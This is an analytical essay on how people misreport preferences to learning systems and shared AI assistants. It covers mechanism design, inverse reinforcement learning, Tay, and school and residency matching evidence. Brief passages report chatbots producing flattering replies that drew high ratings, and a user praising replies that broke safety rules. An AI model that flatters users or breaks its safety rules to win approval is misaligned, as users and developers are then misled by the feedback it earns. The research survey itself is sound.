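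Even harmless steering can spoil data for other uses. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) gives an example with films. Suppose Carla likes 80% of horror films and 10% of comedies, and the platform can recognize only horror fans, comedy fans and people who like everything. If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform shows her equal numbers of horror films and comedies, and she enjoys 45% of them. If she ignores all comedies, it shows her almost nothing but horror, and she enjoys nearly 80%. The platform gets more clicks too. But if it is later changed to show less violence, its data will wrongly suggest that Carla never enjoys a comedy.

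Systems can misread behavior they have influenced even when nobody is trying to steer them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign of sleep reminders. People's responses to the campaign changed what the algorithm learned about them, and late-night use rose by 14.75%. The effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended.

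### Controls and cleverer inference

Explicit controls are the most promising remedy for poor inferences. Haupt and colleagues argue that a system can take likes and "show me less" buttons at face value, because people don't have to give up anything they enjoy to use them. But the participant who gave Blink-182 a thumbs-up wanted more punk and could only ask for it by falsely claiming to like the song. Separate controls for "I like this" and "play more like this" would have made the false answer unnecessary.

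A system can also promise to ignore some behavior. Haupt and colleagues suggest an automatic incognito mode for mainstream videos, so that minority users can watch them without affecting their recommendations. But the system then has less information and may misclassify more people. Such promises also have to be reliable. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows that deleting a saved memory in ChatGPT and asking it to forget the fact doesn't remove the information from the original chat. Deleting individual messages may not be enough, because later replies can still reveal what the deleted messages said. People who discover this will probably go back to hiding things.

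Signals that users don't know about are likely to work only for a while. Cen and colleagues describe how a platform might measure how fast people scroll if likes seem unreliable, until users find out and change how they scroll.

Designers could instead build the system to correct for steering. Haupt and colleagues prove that, in their model, this serves users at least as well on average as taking their behavior at face value. But the correction requires information about people's true tastes to begin with, and most of the system's data already reflects steering. The correction may also misjudge people who don't exaggerate, just as the bank's higher cutoff would exclude someone with a score of 620 who didn't pay to raise it.

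Models of careless users don't solve this problem. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) give chatbot users pairs of replies, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and estimate how attentive users are from how often they prefer the stronger model's reply. Someone who always picks the reply with a certain political slant would look careless if both models showed the slant equally often, and attentive if the stronger model showed it more often.

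Cen and colleagues recommend designing systems that people have no reason to steer and that guarantee them a minimum average benefit, for example by letting them choose among several algorithms. This is a realistic aim for a personal feed. On a shared thermostat, better controls would only make it easier for Carla to ask for 30 degrees, so the assistant would still need a rule such as choosing the median, or demonstrations that she couldn't fake without giving something up.

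## Can an assistance game make honest demonstrations nearly optimal?

Carla can ask for 30 degrees from anywhere, but to demonstrate it she has to turn the dial to 30 and work in the heat. In two workshop papers from July and December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues proposed using such discomfort to keep people honest. If people care enough about the direct results of their own demonstrations, their best choice is to demonstrate what they actually like, and an assistant can learn from watching them. The December paper calls this a *collegial* mechanism.

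The proposal starts from a game called *multi-principal apprenticeship learning*:

1. Each person has a private reward function and acts in the environment while the assistant watches.
2. The assistant infers rewards from all the demonstrations.
3. The assistant then acts, aiming for the highest total of everyone's true rewards.

If demonstrations have no direct value to the people giving them, they are only a complicated way of voting, and Gibbard's theorems rule out any acceptable strategyproof method.

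### Misleading an assistant that matches features

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what someone wants from what they do. A common version assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes spent in each room, and that people are more likely to choose better plans. It looks for the weights that make all the demonstrations together most likely. With those weights, the predicted behavior has the same average features as the demonstrations, so researchers call the method *feature matching*.

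Averages invite exaggeration here too. Suppose a robot will clean the kitchen and the lobby for 40 minutes a day. Ben shows it 10 minutes in the kitchen, but Carla wants 25. If Carla is honest, the robot spends 17.5 minutes there. She can get exactly 25 by demonstrating 2 × 25 − 10 = 40 minutes. With N people, the features to demonstrate are

N × (features wanted) − (sum of the others' features)

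If Ben had shown only 5 minutes, Carla would have needed 45, which doesn't fit into the session. Her best option would have been 40, which gets her 22.5.

In a larger environment, Carla has to find the possible path whose features come closest to this target. Fickinger and colleagues describe a path by how often it makes each move from each place at each step. The path has to begin at the starting point, and each move has to start where the previous one ended. These conditions are linear, so a computer can minimize the squared distance to the target in polynomial time. The calculation is therefore not hard enough to prevent manipulation, although Carla does need to know what the others demonstrated.

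The July paper tested this on a grid of 5 by 6 squares, with three features and 40 steps. The strategic person valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. The solver's best path was the honest one when the other person cared only about the first feature, which the strategic person also liked, but not when the other person cared only about the third. This is a single small simulation, but it fits the idea that conflict between people creates the reason to mislead.

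Research on deceiving a learner supports the same conclusion. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) proves that when a learner commits to a strategy first, the other player can compute in polynomial time which false payoffs are best to imitate. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) shows how a radar can hide its strategy from an adversary by deliberately choosing slightly worse responses. Changing the inference method may not do much to prevent such deception, because *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) describes a way to mislead an observer without knowing which method the observer uses.

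### Copying people or optimizing for them

The formula for the best lie brings the robot's features close to the ones Carla wants, but that doesn't always give her the highest reward. The July paper is more careful about this than the December one, and describes its solver as heuristic and its answers as approximate.

Suppose the robot watches Ana, Ben and Carla each clean one room, then cleans one room itself. A clean lobby is worth 1 to Carla, a clean kitchen 0.9 and a clean meeting room 0. Ana cleans the kitchen and Ben cleans the meeting room. For now, we count only what the robot's own cleaning is worth to Carla.

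| Carla demonstrates | Robot cleans the room people showed most | Robot picks each room as often as people showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby (honest) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In the last column, the robot only reproduces the average of the demonstrations, which is in effect a random dictatorship. Carla's demonstration makes up a third of that average. Because her reward is a weighted sum of features, she does best by showing her favorite room, whatever the others show.

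The lie helps in the middle column because the robot carries out the single best plan for the rewards it infers, as the July paper's robot does. The same distinction explained why the results of two papers on RLHF seemed to conflict. In the example of Carla's 40 minutes in the kitchen, lying helped her even though the robot only copied the average, because she wanted a particular number of minutes rather than as many as possible.

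### What the demonstration has to be worth

Cleaning the kitchen instead of the lobby also costs Carla something directly, because she ends up with the room she likes less. Fickinger and colleagues add this to the model by supposing that each person maximizes

β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (expected reward from the assistant's action)

The number β says how much a person cares about the demonstration itself relative to what the assistant does later. Let R be the largest possible reward and Δ the smallest gap between a person's best option and a worse one. A false demonstration costs at least βΔ. If no reward is negative, it can gain at most R, when it turns the worst result into the best. Honesty is therefore safe if

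β > R/Δ

When all rewards are whole numbers, the gap is at least 1 and the condition becomes β > R. In Carla's case R is 1 and Δ is 0.1, so β must exceed 10. At β = 12, she loses 1.2 by showing the kitchen, more than she could gain from any result.

The bound is higher than Carla's case requires, since her lie gains her only 0.27 and she stops lying once β exceeds 2.7. But it holds for any method the assistant might use, and the assistant doesn't have to know what Carla wants, only roughly how large the gaps are. The gaps can be tiny, though, and the bound grows as they shrink. If the kitchen were worth 0.999 to her, the bound would be 1,000.

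The theorem needs two corrections. The first concerns length. The December paper states the condition for single steps but applies it to whole paths. Suppose a path has 40 steps, each worth 0 or 1. The stated condition is β > 1. But a lie that costs Carla one point during her demonstration could gain her up to 40 points when the robot acts for 40 steps, so β must exceed 40. With T steps, the safe condition is

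β > TR/D

where D is the gap in total reward between a person's best path and the next best. For rewards that aren't whole numbers, D can be much smaller than the gap for one step. A two-step path worth 1 + 0 beats one worth 0.5 + 0.49 by only 0.01, even though the best single step beats the next best by 0.5.

Ties cause the other problem. Suppose Carla likes the lobby and the kitchen equally and doesn't care about the meeting room. If Ana shows the kitchen and Ben shows the meeting room, Carla should show the kitchen, but if Ana shows the lobby instead, Carla should show the lobby. Neither choice is dominant, however large β is. A large β guarantees only that people choose among their own favorites. Both of Carla's choices are honest, so the damage is small, but ties are common among long paths because several routes lead to the same place.

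In the December paper's gridworld, the strategic person became honest when β rose above about 100, and total welfare then increased significantly. This threshold can't be compared with the bounds above, because the solver weighs the demonstration's reward against a squared distance between features rather than against the reward from the robot's path. Honesty doesn't always raise welfare, though. If Ana values only the kitchen and Ben only the meeting room, each at 1, the kitchen is worth 1.9 in total and each of the other rooms 1. With Carla's lie, the robot cleans the kitchen, but if she is honest, it picks a room at random, which is worth 1.3 on average.

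### How much a moderate cost helps

Even when β is too small to rule out lying, it makes lying worthwhile less often. Both papers illustrate this with an example in which three people vote among three options by plurality and ties are broken at random. Each person's utilities add up to 1, and every such set of utilities is equally likely.

A false vote can help only if the other two people split between one's second and third choices. An honest vote then causes a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average. Voting for the second choice makes it win. Write u₁ and u₂ for the utilities of the first and second choices. If people also receive what they demonstrate, a lie pays when

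u₂ − 1/3 > β(u₁ − u₂)

The share of utilities that satisfy this is 1/(3 + 6β). It is 1/3 when the vote is only an announcement (β = 0), 1/9 when β is 1, and 1/63 when β is 10.

The December paper gives the same 1/3 and 1/9. The July paper instead states that 1/9 of utilities are manipulable by announcing but not by demonstrating. The calculation gives that share as 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, so the July paper appears to have mistakenly used the share that remains manipulable by demonstrating.

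### Taking turns at the controls

A designer can raise the stakes of the demonstration phase by making it longer. In the July paper's *bandit apprentice* game, people take turns operating the robot. The game is named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payoffs. Here, though, each person already knows what every option is worth to them, and the robot observes only their choices. After everyone has had T turns, the robot makes one choice itself.

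Suppose again that a person's best option is worth 1 and the next best 0.9. Every false turn costs at least 0.1, and the robot's final choice is worth at most 1, so more than ten false turns can never pay. Fickinger and colleagues express this as a share. If T is greater than

R / ((1 − h)Δ)

then anyone who shows their favorite in less than a fraction h of their turns would do better by always showing it. For h = 0.9, everyone needs more than 100 turns.

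With more turns, a person can worthwhilely lie in a smaller share of them, but the number of worthwhile lies doesn't fall. One false turn still loses the person only 0.1 and might change the robot's choice, so the robot must use a rule that a few turns can't sway. In the July paper, the robot finds the option each person chose most often and then holds a plurality vote among those options. To change their vote, people have to lie in at least half their turns. With T = 21, that takes 11 lies, which lose them at least 1.1 and gain them at most 1. In general, people can't gain by lying if T > 2R/Δ, leaving aside ties. The vote is then strategyproof, even though it has no dictator and allows more than two options.

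This also requires people to choose independently on their turns. If Ben promises to pick Carla's favorite on all his later turns as long as she picks his favorite first, she may gain by agreeing.

The larger difficulty is that the robot in this game acts only once. If it cleans a room every working day for a year, a lie can affect 250 choices, and the same guarantee requires more than 5,000 turns from each person. According to the July paper, people put less weight on demonstrations the more often the robot will act. If a demonstration is worth as much to Carla as one cleaning by the robot, a β above 10 means she cleans at least 11 times for each time the robot does, which saves her so little work that the robot is hardly worth having.

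### Showing a whole ranking

Honest demonstrations still reveal only what people like best. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ana and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben. The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but neither person would ever demonstrate it. Although a robot serving one honest person loses nothing by copying that person's favorite, a robot serving several people can lose the same amount of total value in every round, however long it watches.

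Both papers therefore propose a second mechanism, which leads people to demonstrate all the options in order:

1. In round t, each person chooses an option. If they haven't chosen it before, the robot carries it out and adds 1/t to that option's score.
2. After each round, there is a small chance that the robot stops and makes its final choice completely at random. With ten options, the chance is 6.7%.
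3. If all the rounds finish, the robot draws its final choice with probability proportional to the scores.

People want their favorites early because the game may stop before their next turn and because they prefer rewards sooner. The July paper apparently misstates the chance of stopping, giving a value equivalent to 93%. With the December formula, the robot chooses completely at random half the time and uses the scores otherwise.

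With m options, the *distortion* of this mechanism, here the best possible welfare divided by the expected welfare in the worst case, is O(√(m log m)), which means that it grows no faster than a constant times √(m log m). The proof is short if each person's utilities add up to 1. An option that a person ranks in place r is worth at most 1/r to them, so each option's score is at least its total utility. Let s be the best option's average utility and Hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The scores then choose the best option with probability at least s/Hₘ, and a completely random choice is worth 1/m per person on average. The expected welfare per person is therefore at least

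½ (s²/Hₘ + 1/m) ≥ s/√(m Hₘ)

The distortion is at most √(m Hₘ). For ten options, this bound is 5.4, which guarantees 18% of the best possible welfare, compared with 10% for choosing at random. For 100 options, the bound is 22.8, which guarantees about 4%, compared with 1%.

These are worst-case guarantees, and the mechanism can do worse than chance in a particular case. With Ana and Ben's utilities, the middle option gets the lowest score. The robot's choice gives them an average total utility of 0.661, while picking at random would give 0.667. A ranking can't show that the middle option is worth 0.4 to both of them. If it were worth only 0.1, with 0.9 for their favorites, they would demonstrate the same order.

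This mechanism doesn't need demonstrations to keep people honest. Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018), in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections*, had already obtained the same guarantee from stated rankings. Each person's ranking adds fixed amounts of probability to the options, the most to the first and the least to the last, so ranking honestly is best for them whatever the others do. They also proved that no strategyproof rule based on rankings can improve on √(m log m) by more than a constant factor. According to Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, even a rule that ignores strategic behavior can only lower this to the order of √m. Unless people need to try the options to find out what they like, the assistant could ask for a ranking instead, so that nobody has to try their least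 favorite.

### Where false demonstrations hurt

A collegial mechanism seems to suit the thermostat, except that Carla could turn the dial to 30 on days when she works from home and wouldn't feel the result. The assistant would have to ignore settings chosen by people who aren't in the room and, more generally, check that each demonstration affects the person giving it.

It also can't assume that everyone has the same β. Someone who tidies the office once and will then live with the robot's choices for years has a small β, as does anyone with a strong interest in what the assistant does for other people. If only a few people are dishonest, they gain influence over the assistant, and they are likely to be the ones who care most about its later behavior.

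Tay, the Twitter chatbot, is the December paper's main real-world example. Fickinger and colleagues identify three problems with it: its users knew they could manipulate it, they wanted entertainment while Microsoft wanted it to imitate a normal person, and the pranksters wanted something different from other users. The researchers argue that the problem wouldn't have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where profanity has consequences.

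That is probably true, but it relies on a different kind of deterrent. The pranksters seem to have enjoyed sending racist messages, so their demonstrations were honest in the model's sense. A work account would have stopped them by making the messages embarrassing, but it would also discourage sincere but unpopular views. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives a similar example from chat logs, in which a user praised a chatbot for replies that broke its safety rules. The praise may well have been sincere, but a system that learned from it would reinforce the behavior.

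Ratings offer almost no protection, because a click has hardly any direct effect. They can also mislead when users aren't being strategic. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that a chatbot's users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers decided not to train directly on predicted ratings and used them only as an additional score for ranking replies.

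Corrections are more promising. If a user asks a chatbot to make a reply shorter, the next reply will probably be shorter, so a user who sends a false correction gets a reply they don't want. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for personalizing a model from such messages, assumes that corrections improve the next reply on average, by the user's own standards. A developer who trained a shared model on corrections could benefit from this incentive. But someone determined to influence millions of later replies would accept one worse reply, and could open a chat just to send false corrections.

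When demonstrating takes effort, some people may not bother. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models group members who decide how much of their preferences to reveal to a shared AI when revealing them is a burden. Members who agree rely on each other to reveal their preferences, while members who disagree reveal more once the other side has revealed enough. An assistant that learned only from volunteers could therefore underestimate how many people share a view.

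### Making the assistant wait

A designer can also reduce the gain from a lie by delaying it. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study a learner that repeatedly acts first and watches how one person responds. Suppose the person values each round at a fraction γ of the one before, and no round is worth more than 1. If the learner waits D rounds before using what it sees, misleading it can gain at most

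γ^D / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.9, a delay of 44 rounds brings this below the 0.1 that Carla loses by showing the kitchen. For γ = 0.99, the delay must be 688 rounds. The method therefore works well with impatient people, but patient people would have to wait a long time for any help. The theorem covers one person at a time, so an office would need a new proof that accounts for how several people's demonstrations combine.

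No published work appears to have tested collegial mechanisms with real people or extended the 2020 theorems. Most later research on assistance games has returned to the case of a single person who shares the assistant's goal, as in the papers by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues. Yang and colleagues cite the proposal, but nobody in their tests has preferences to misrepresent. On truthful reporting, the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) points to mechanisms that charge the people who give feedback or change how much weight they get.

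In a simple experiment, researchers could have people demonstrate a temperature to a learning thermostat and vary how many minutes they then have to spend at it. This would show whether people work out that exaggerating would help them, and how much discomfort it takes before they stop.

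## How often do people misreport when honesty is their best strategy?

A strategyproof rule gives people no reason to lie, but they may not realize this. The best evidence on how they behave comes from *deferred acceptance*, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Many school systems, universities and hospitals use it to match applicants to places.

Applicants rank the programs, and programs rank the applicants. Everyone first applies to their top choice. Each program provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. If a full program later gets an application from someone it ranks above an applicant it was keeping, it drops the lowest-ranked applicant. The places become final when the rejections stop.

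Suppose programs X, Y and Z have one place each. Ana and Carla rank them X, Y, Z, while Ben ranks them Y, X, Z. Program X prefers Ana to Carla and Carla to Ben, and program Y prefers Carla to Ben and Ben to Ana. Ana and Ben apply first, and X provisionally accepts Ana while Y provisionally accepts Ben. Carla then applies to X, which keeps Ana, and next to Y, which drops Ben to take her. Ben applies to X, which rejects him, so he ends up at Z. Carla lost nothing by trying X first, because Y could still replace Ben with her.

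The other applicants' lists and the programs' rankings determine which programs would take Carla, in this case Y and Z. The procedure gives her whichever of these she ranks higher. A false list can't make another program take her and may get her the one she likes less, so honesty is a dominant strategy for applicants. Programs can sometimes gain by misreporting.

### Applicants who turn down money

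Researchers usually can't observe what applicants want. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer avoided this problem by studying psychology programs in Israel, some of which offer the same place with and without a scholarship. Applicants rank the two versions separately. The lists stay secret and the scholarship has no conditions, so hardly anyone should prefer the unfunded version. The matching system also advised applicants in every email to rank honestly. Yet of the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included such an unfunded place, 137 (19.5%) either ranked it above the funded one or left the funded one out.

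Hungarian universities offer many programs both with and without a tuition waiver, and applicants can add the waiver version to their list at no charge. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11% of applicants gave up a free chance of a waiver. Asking for the waiver can never hurt applicants, even though Hungary's system isn't fully strategyproof. They pay extra to list more than three programs, so they may need to think about which to include.

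In the United States, a version of deferred acceptance assigns new doctors to hospitals for their residency training. Simulations suggest that at most nine of the 20,000 or more applicants in a year could gain by misreporting. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) surveyed 579 medical students shortly after they submitted their rankings of programs. About 17% said their ranking didn't match their true preferences, but only 5% gave strategic reasons. Most of the others mentioned family or location. These students may well have ranked honestly but taken "preferences" to mean only their views of the programs.

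Surveys probably miss some strategic lists. Of 53 Israeli applicants who had misranked a scholarship and later answered a survey, only 29 admitted it. Questions about future behavior can produce much higher figures. In Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues' *Misunderstanding the Match* (2020), 63% of 140 students at one medical school said their perceived competitiveness would have at least a moderate influence on their list.

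In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) tested 1,714 medical students just after they had submitted their real residency rankings. The students ranked five imaginary hospitals that paid between $7.50 and $50 in gift cards, and the researchers told them that the usual residency procedure would decide where they matched. Every student had some chance at every hospital, so ranking the hospitals in any order other than highest to lowest payment reduced their expected earnings.

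| People | What counts as a misreport | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli psychology applicants | Ranking an unfunded place above the funded version, or leaving the funded version out | 19.5% of lists |
| Hungarian university applicants | Giving up a free chance of a tuition waiver | 11% of applicants |
| US medical students, survey | Saying they had ranked strategically | 5% of students |
| US medical students, paid exercise | Ranking hospitals out of order of payment, or leaving some out | 23.3% of students |

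The Israeli and Hungarian figures cover only one kind of misreport. They would miss an applicant who left out their favorite university because they expected a rejection. The paid exercise detects every kind, but the choice is artificial. It seems to partly reflect real behavior, since 33% of the students who said they had misreported in the real match also misreported in the exercise, compared with 23% of the others.

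### Most of these misreports cost nothing

Someone who has no chance of a scholarship loses nothing by ranking it last. Hassidim and colleagues estimated how often misreporting did harm by correcting the false lists and running the match again. They counted 130 such lists after removing the earlier lists of people who applied in both years. Three people gained a scholarship when the researchers moved each funded place just above its unfunded version, and ten did when they moved the funded places to the top of the list. Between 2% and 8% of these misreports therefore lost the applicant a scholarship.

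In Hungary, between 12.3% and 18.7% of the mistakes changed the applicant's outcome, and those mistakes cost an average of $6,600. Roughly one or two in every hundred applicants made such a costly mistake.

In the medical students' exercise, those who misreported earned an average of $18.20, compared with $22.80 for the rest. But the researchers had randomly assigned each student a test score, and students with low scores misreported more often and had worse chances. Part of the $4.60 gap comes from the scores rather than from misreporting.

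Misreports distort the data even when they don't harm the people who make them. In an earlier version of their study, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2018), Shorrer and Sóvágó warn against taking school lists at face value. If families have priority at nearby schools and rank popular schools lower because they expect strong competition, their lists exaggerate how much they care about distance. A city that used those lists to decide which schools to expand could choose the wrong ones.

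### When honesty is obviously best

Laboratory experiments can assign preferences by paying participants more for some places than for others. In a 2006 school choice experiment by Chen and Sönmez, about 30% of participants misreported under deferred acceptance, according to Hassidim and colleagues. In other experiments, the share of false lists has ranged from 19% to 45%. Participants have little time and little money at stake, and researchers often avoid telling them that honesty is best. Israeli applicants misreported only somewhat less often, even though they had months to prepare and had been told repeatedly that honesty was best.

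The way people are asked for their preferences also matters. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) introduced *obvious strategyproofness*, the stricter standard mentioned earlier. This standard requires that, from the point where a lie first differs from honesty, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of the lie. People can then see that honesty is best without working through what others might do case by case.

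Suppose a painting is worth $10 to Carla. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidding $10 is a dominant strategy. But if she bids $10 she might lose, and if she bids $11 she might win at $6. To see why $10 is still the right bid, she has to notice that whenever $11 would win at $6, $10 would too. She doesn't need this reasoning in an auction where the price rises until only one bidder remains. Staying in until $10 can't leave her worse off than quitting earlier, and staying in past $10 can't gain her anything.

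Li compared three pairs of procedures in the laboratory. Both procedures in a pair carried out the same rule, but only one was obviously strategyproof. In all three pairs, participants played their dominant strategy significantly more often under the obviously strategyproof version, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback. In one pair, people either ranked four prizes in advance or picked from the remaining prizes when their turn came. When they ranked the prizes in advance, 29% of the lists were out of order.

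An assistant could use the same idea for some shared settings. If it starts the thermostat at 10 degrees and raises it until somebody says "stop", it implements the rule that the lowest report wins. Suppose Carla wants 25. Stopping early gives her the current temperature, while waiting gives her either that or something closer to 25, so honesty is obviously best. If the assistant instead waits for the second of three people to say "stop", it gets the median, but honesty is no longer obviously best. At 17 degrees, Carla might fear that both the others are about to stop, which would leave her with 17. If she says "stop" now, she could still get 25 if both the others wait until 25. The best result of lying is therefore better than the worst result of honesty.

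The stricter standard, obvious strategyproofness, excludes many useful rules. Rees-Jones and Skowronek note that no obviously strategyproof procedure can replace deferred acceptance if the match has to be stable, meaning that no applicant and program both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Pycia and Troyan (2016), in *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, prove that in a broad class of problems without payments, the only obviously strategyproof rule that is efficient and treats everyone alike is to let people choose in turn, in a random order. In a vote on a single shared option, this becomes a random dictatorship, where one randomly chosen person decides for everyone. Making honesty obviously the best strategy can therefore require giving up compromises such as the median.

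### When lying can pay

Under the Boston rule, schools' acceptances in each round are final. In the example with three programs, Y would permanently accept Ben in the first round, and Carla, having tried X first, would end up at Z. If she ranked Y first, she would get Y and Ben would get Z, so Ben benefits from her honesty. Rees-Jones and Skowronek describe the people who gain under such rules as strategically savvy and disproportionately affluent.

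Even when a rule can reward lying, being willing to lie isn't enough to gain from it. The best lie depends on what others do, and laboratory participants often fail to find it even with plenty of repetition and feedback. Hassidim and colleagues also raise the possibility that some people misreport under any rule. Changing from the Boston rule to deferred acceptance protects honest applicants and gives people who respond to incentives a reason to be honest, but it doesn't help anyone who would misreport under both rules.

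Harvard Business School's course draft shows that a strategyproof replacement can be worse than the system it replaces. Students submit rankings, and a computer assigns them one course at a time in turn. Suppose Carla's favorite is a little-known seminar with plenty of room, and her second choice is a finance course that fills up in the first round. If she ranks them honestly, she gets only the seminar, but if she puts finance first, she gets both. In *Strategic Behavior in Multi-unit Assignment Problems*, Budish and Cantillon found that students overstated their preference for popular courses, which made those courses even more crowded. The incentive to misreport remains in a large class, so the draft isn't strategyproof in the large either.

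This behavior hurt students overall. Yet in the published paper, *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (2012), Budish and Cantillon found that welfare was still higher than under a standard strategyproof alternative, in which students take turns in random order, each choosing a whole timetable at once. Under that rule, a student near the front can take the last place in a course they barely want, while those near the back get only what is left. This is a good reason to measure a rule's outcomes, including the effects of misreporting, before replacing it with a strategyproof one.

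### Why people misreport anyway

The most consistent finding is that people misreport more when they expect to do badly. Israeli applicants whom no program had ranked were more than twice as likely to misrank a scholarship as applicants ranked by at least one program. In 2012 the Hungarian government sharply cut the number of tuition waivers in fields such as business and law, and mistakes in those fields more than quadrupled. *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (2024), a later version of the Hungarian analysis, concludes that these mistakes respond to economic incentives.

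People also misreport more when their prospects are poor purely by chance. Hassidim and colleagues reanalyzed the part of Li's experiment in which people drew a random priority number and then ranked prizes in advance. They estimate that the same person was about three times as likely to misreport with the worst number as with the best.

Some of these people presumably thought their answer made no difference, but the costly mistakes in Hungary show that they were sometimes wrong. In Li's data, people lost an average of 21 cents each time they submitted a false list, compared with average earnings of 64 cents per round.

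Some misreporting also comes from misunderstanding. In a 2014 survey, 18% of Israeli applicants said there was a strategic advantage in ranking programs where they had a better chance, although the question reminded them there was none. Most couldn't explain why. The US medical students who did better on a reasoning test misreported slightly less.

Distrust explains less of the misreporting than one might expect. About 97% of the medical students trusted the organization that runs the match. Most didn't trust other students to rank honestly, but this had no measurable effect on their own behavior. Users of an AI product may have better reasons for distrust. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), Google wrongly described its advertising auction as strategyproof, apparently by mistake.

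Poor advice is a more plausible cause. Medical students who got advice from the match's website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank honestly in the exercise. Advice from other students was associated with an increase of only 4 points, which disappeared after the researchers accounted for other factors. These are correlations, and careful students may be more likely both to read official advice and to rank honestly.

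A person may also rank a favorite low to avoid the disappointment of not getting it. Economists call this *expectations-based loss aversion*, and a false list can be the right choice for someone who has it. Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested this by asking a random half of the students where they expected to match and reminding them of their answer before they ranked the hospitals. This had no significant effect, but a brief reminder is a weak test of feelings about a career.

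Unusual preferences can't explain all the apparent misreporting either. Of 289 Israeli applicants' lists that included both the funded and unfunded versions of several programs, 24 ranked the funded place higher for one program but not for another. An applicant who disliked scholarships on principle would have ranked the unfunded place higher every time.

### Explaining the rule

If people misreport partly because they misunderstand the mechanism, better explanations should help. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues tested five ways of explaining deferred acceptance on 542 people in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024). Each person then played ten rounds for money against three computerized participants, with no advice on how to rank, and took a test on whether lying could help.

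| What people learned | Average test score | Lists in honest order |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing about the rule | 54% | 48% |
| How deferred acceptance works, step by step | 56% | 56% |
| The same rule as a menu, with every step of the calculation | 58% | 50% |
| A textbook definition of strategyproofness in plain words | 62% | 53% |
| Only that there is a menu | 71% | 59% |

The last group learned that the other participants' rankings determine which prizes they can get, and that they will receive whichever of those prizes they rank highest. This short description worked better than teaching the whole procedure. About 76% of those who learned the procedure could work out a result on their own at the first attempt, but they hardly understood any better why honesty was safe.

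The effect on behavior was small on average. The rounds were designed to tempt people into strategizing, for example by often giving them a low priority for their most valuable prize, so the low rates of honesty aren't typical. But people who scored above roughly 75% to 80% on the test mostly ranked honestly in 80% to 100% of rounds, while those below that level did so about half the time, so partial understanding seems to change behavior little. People who reason well may also do better on both tasks, in which case raising someone's score wouldn't necessarily change their behavior as much.

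Some rules are easier to explain than others. In *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022, updated September 2026), Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas give menu descriptions of both deferred acceptance and *top trading cycles*, a strategyproof rule in which people exchange places. For top trading cycles, the new description also yields a proof that the traditional description is strategyproof, but they prove that this approach can't work for deferred acceptance.

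The median is easier to explain than either. An assistant could tell Carla: "The others' answers set a range, and you'll get the temperature in that range that is closest to your answer."

### What carries over to assistants

People in the matching studies knew they were submitting a ranking, and those in the field studies could read how the system would use it. An assistant's users often don't know that they are reporting a preference or how the assistant will use it. Someone who doesn't realize that turning a dial counts as a report has no reason to fake it, so people may behave more naturally at first if the rules aren't explained. But in the music-player experiment, a single sentence about what the system learns was enough to change what people did.

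The exact rates probably don't carry over. Applicants compete for separate places, while people in an office share one temperature, and a wrong thermostat setting matters much less than a lost scholarship. The tendency to give up on unlikely options seems more general. Carla might ask for 21 degrees because she assumes that nobody will agree to 25. With Ana at 18 and Ben at 20, the median is 20 either way. But if Ben wanted 26 that day, her cautious answer would give her 21 instead of the 25 she wanted. The assistant would also record that she likes 21. If many people with minority tastes did this, the assistant would underestimate how much they differ from everyone else.

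Explaining the rule helps only if the rule is strategyproof. Carla would learn to say 30 from a clear explanation of averaging. A developer that trains a model on pooled ratings would have the same problem, and it would repeat Google's mistake if it told labelers that honesty is always best for them.

A personal assistant that submits the report for the user prevents some errors, such as leaving out a free option, but it can also pass on the user's misunderstanding. If Carla tells it she wants 21 degrees, it will report 21. It would do better to ask what temperature she would choose if she had the room to herself.
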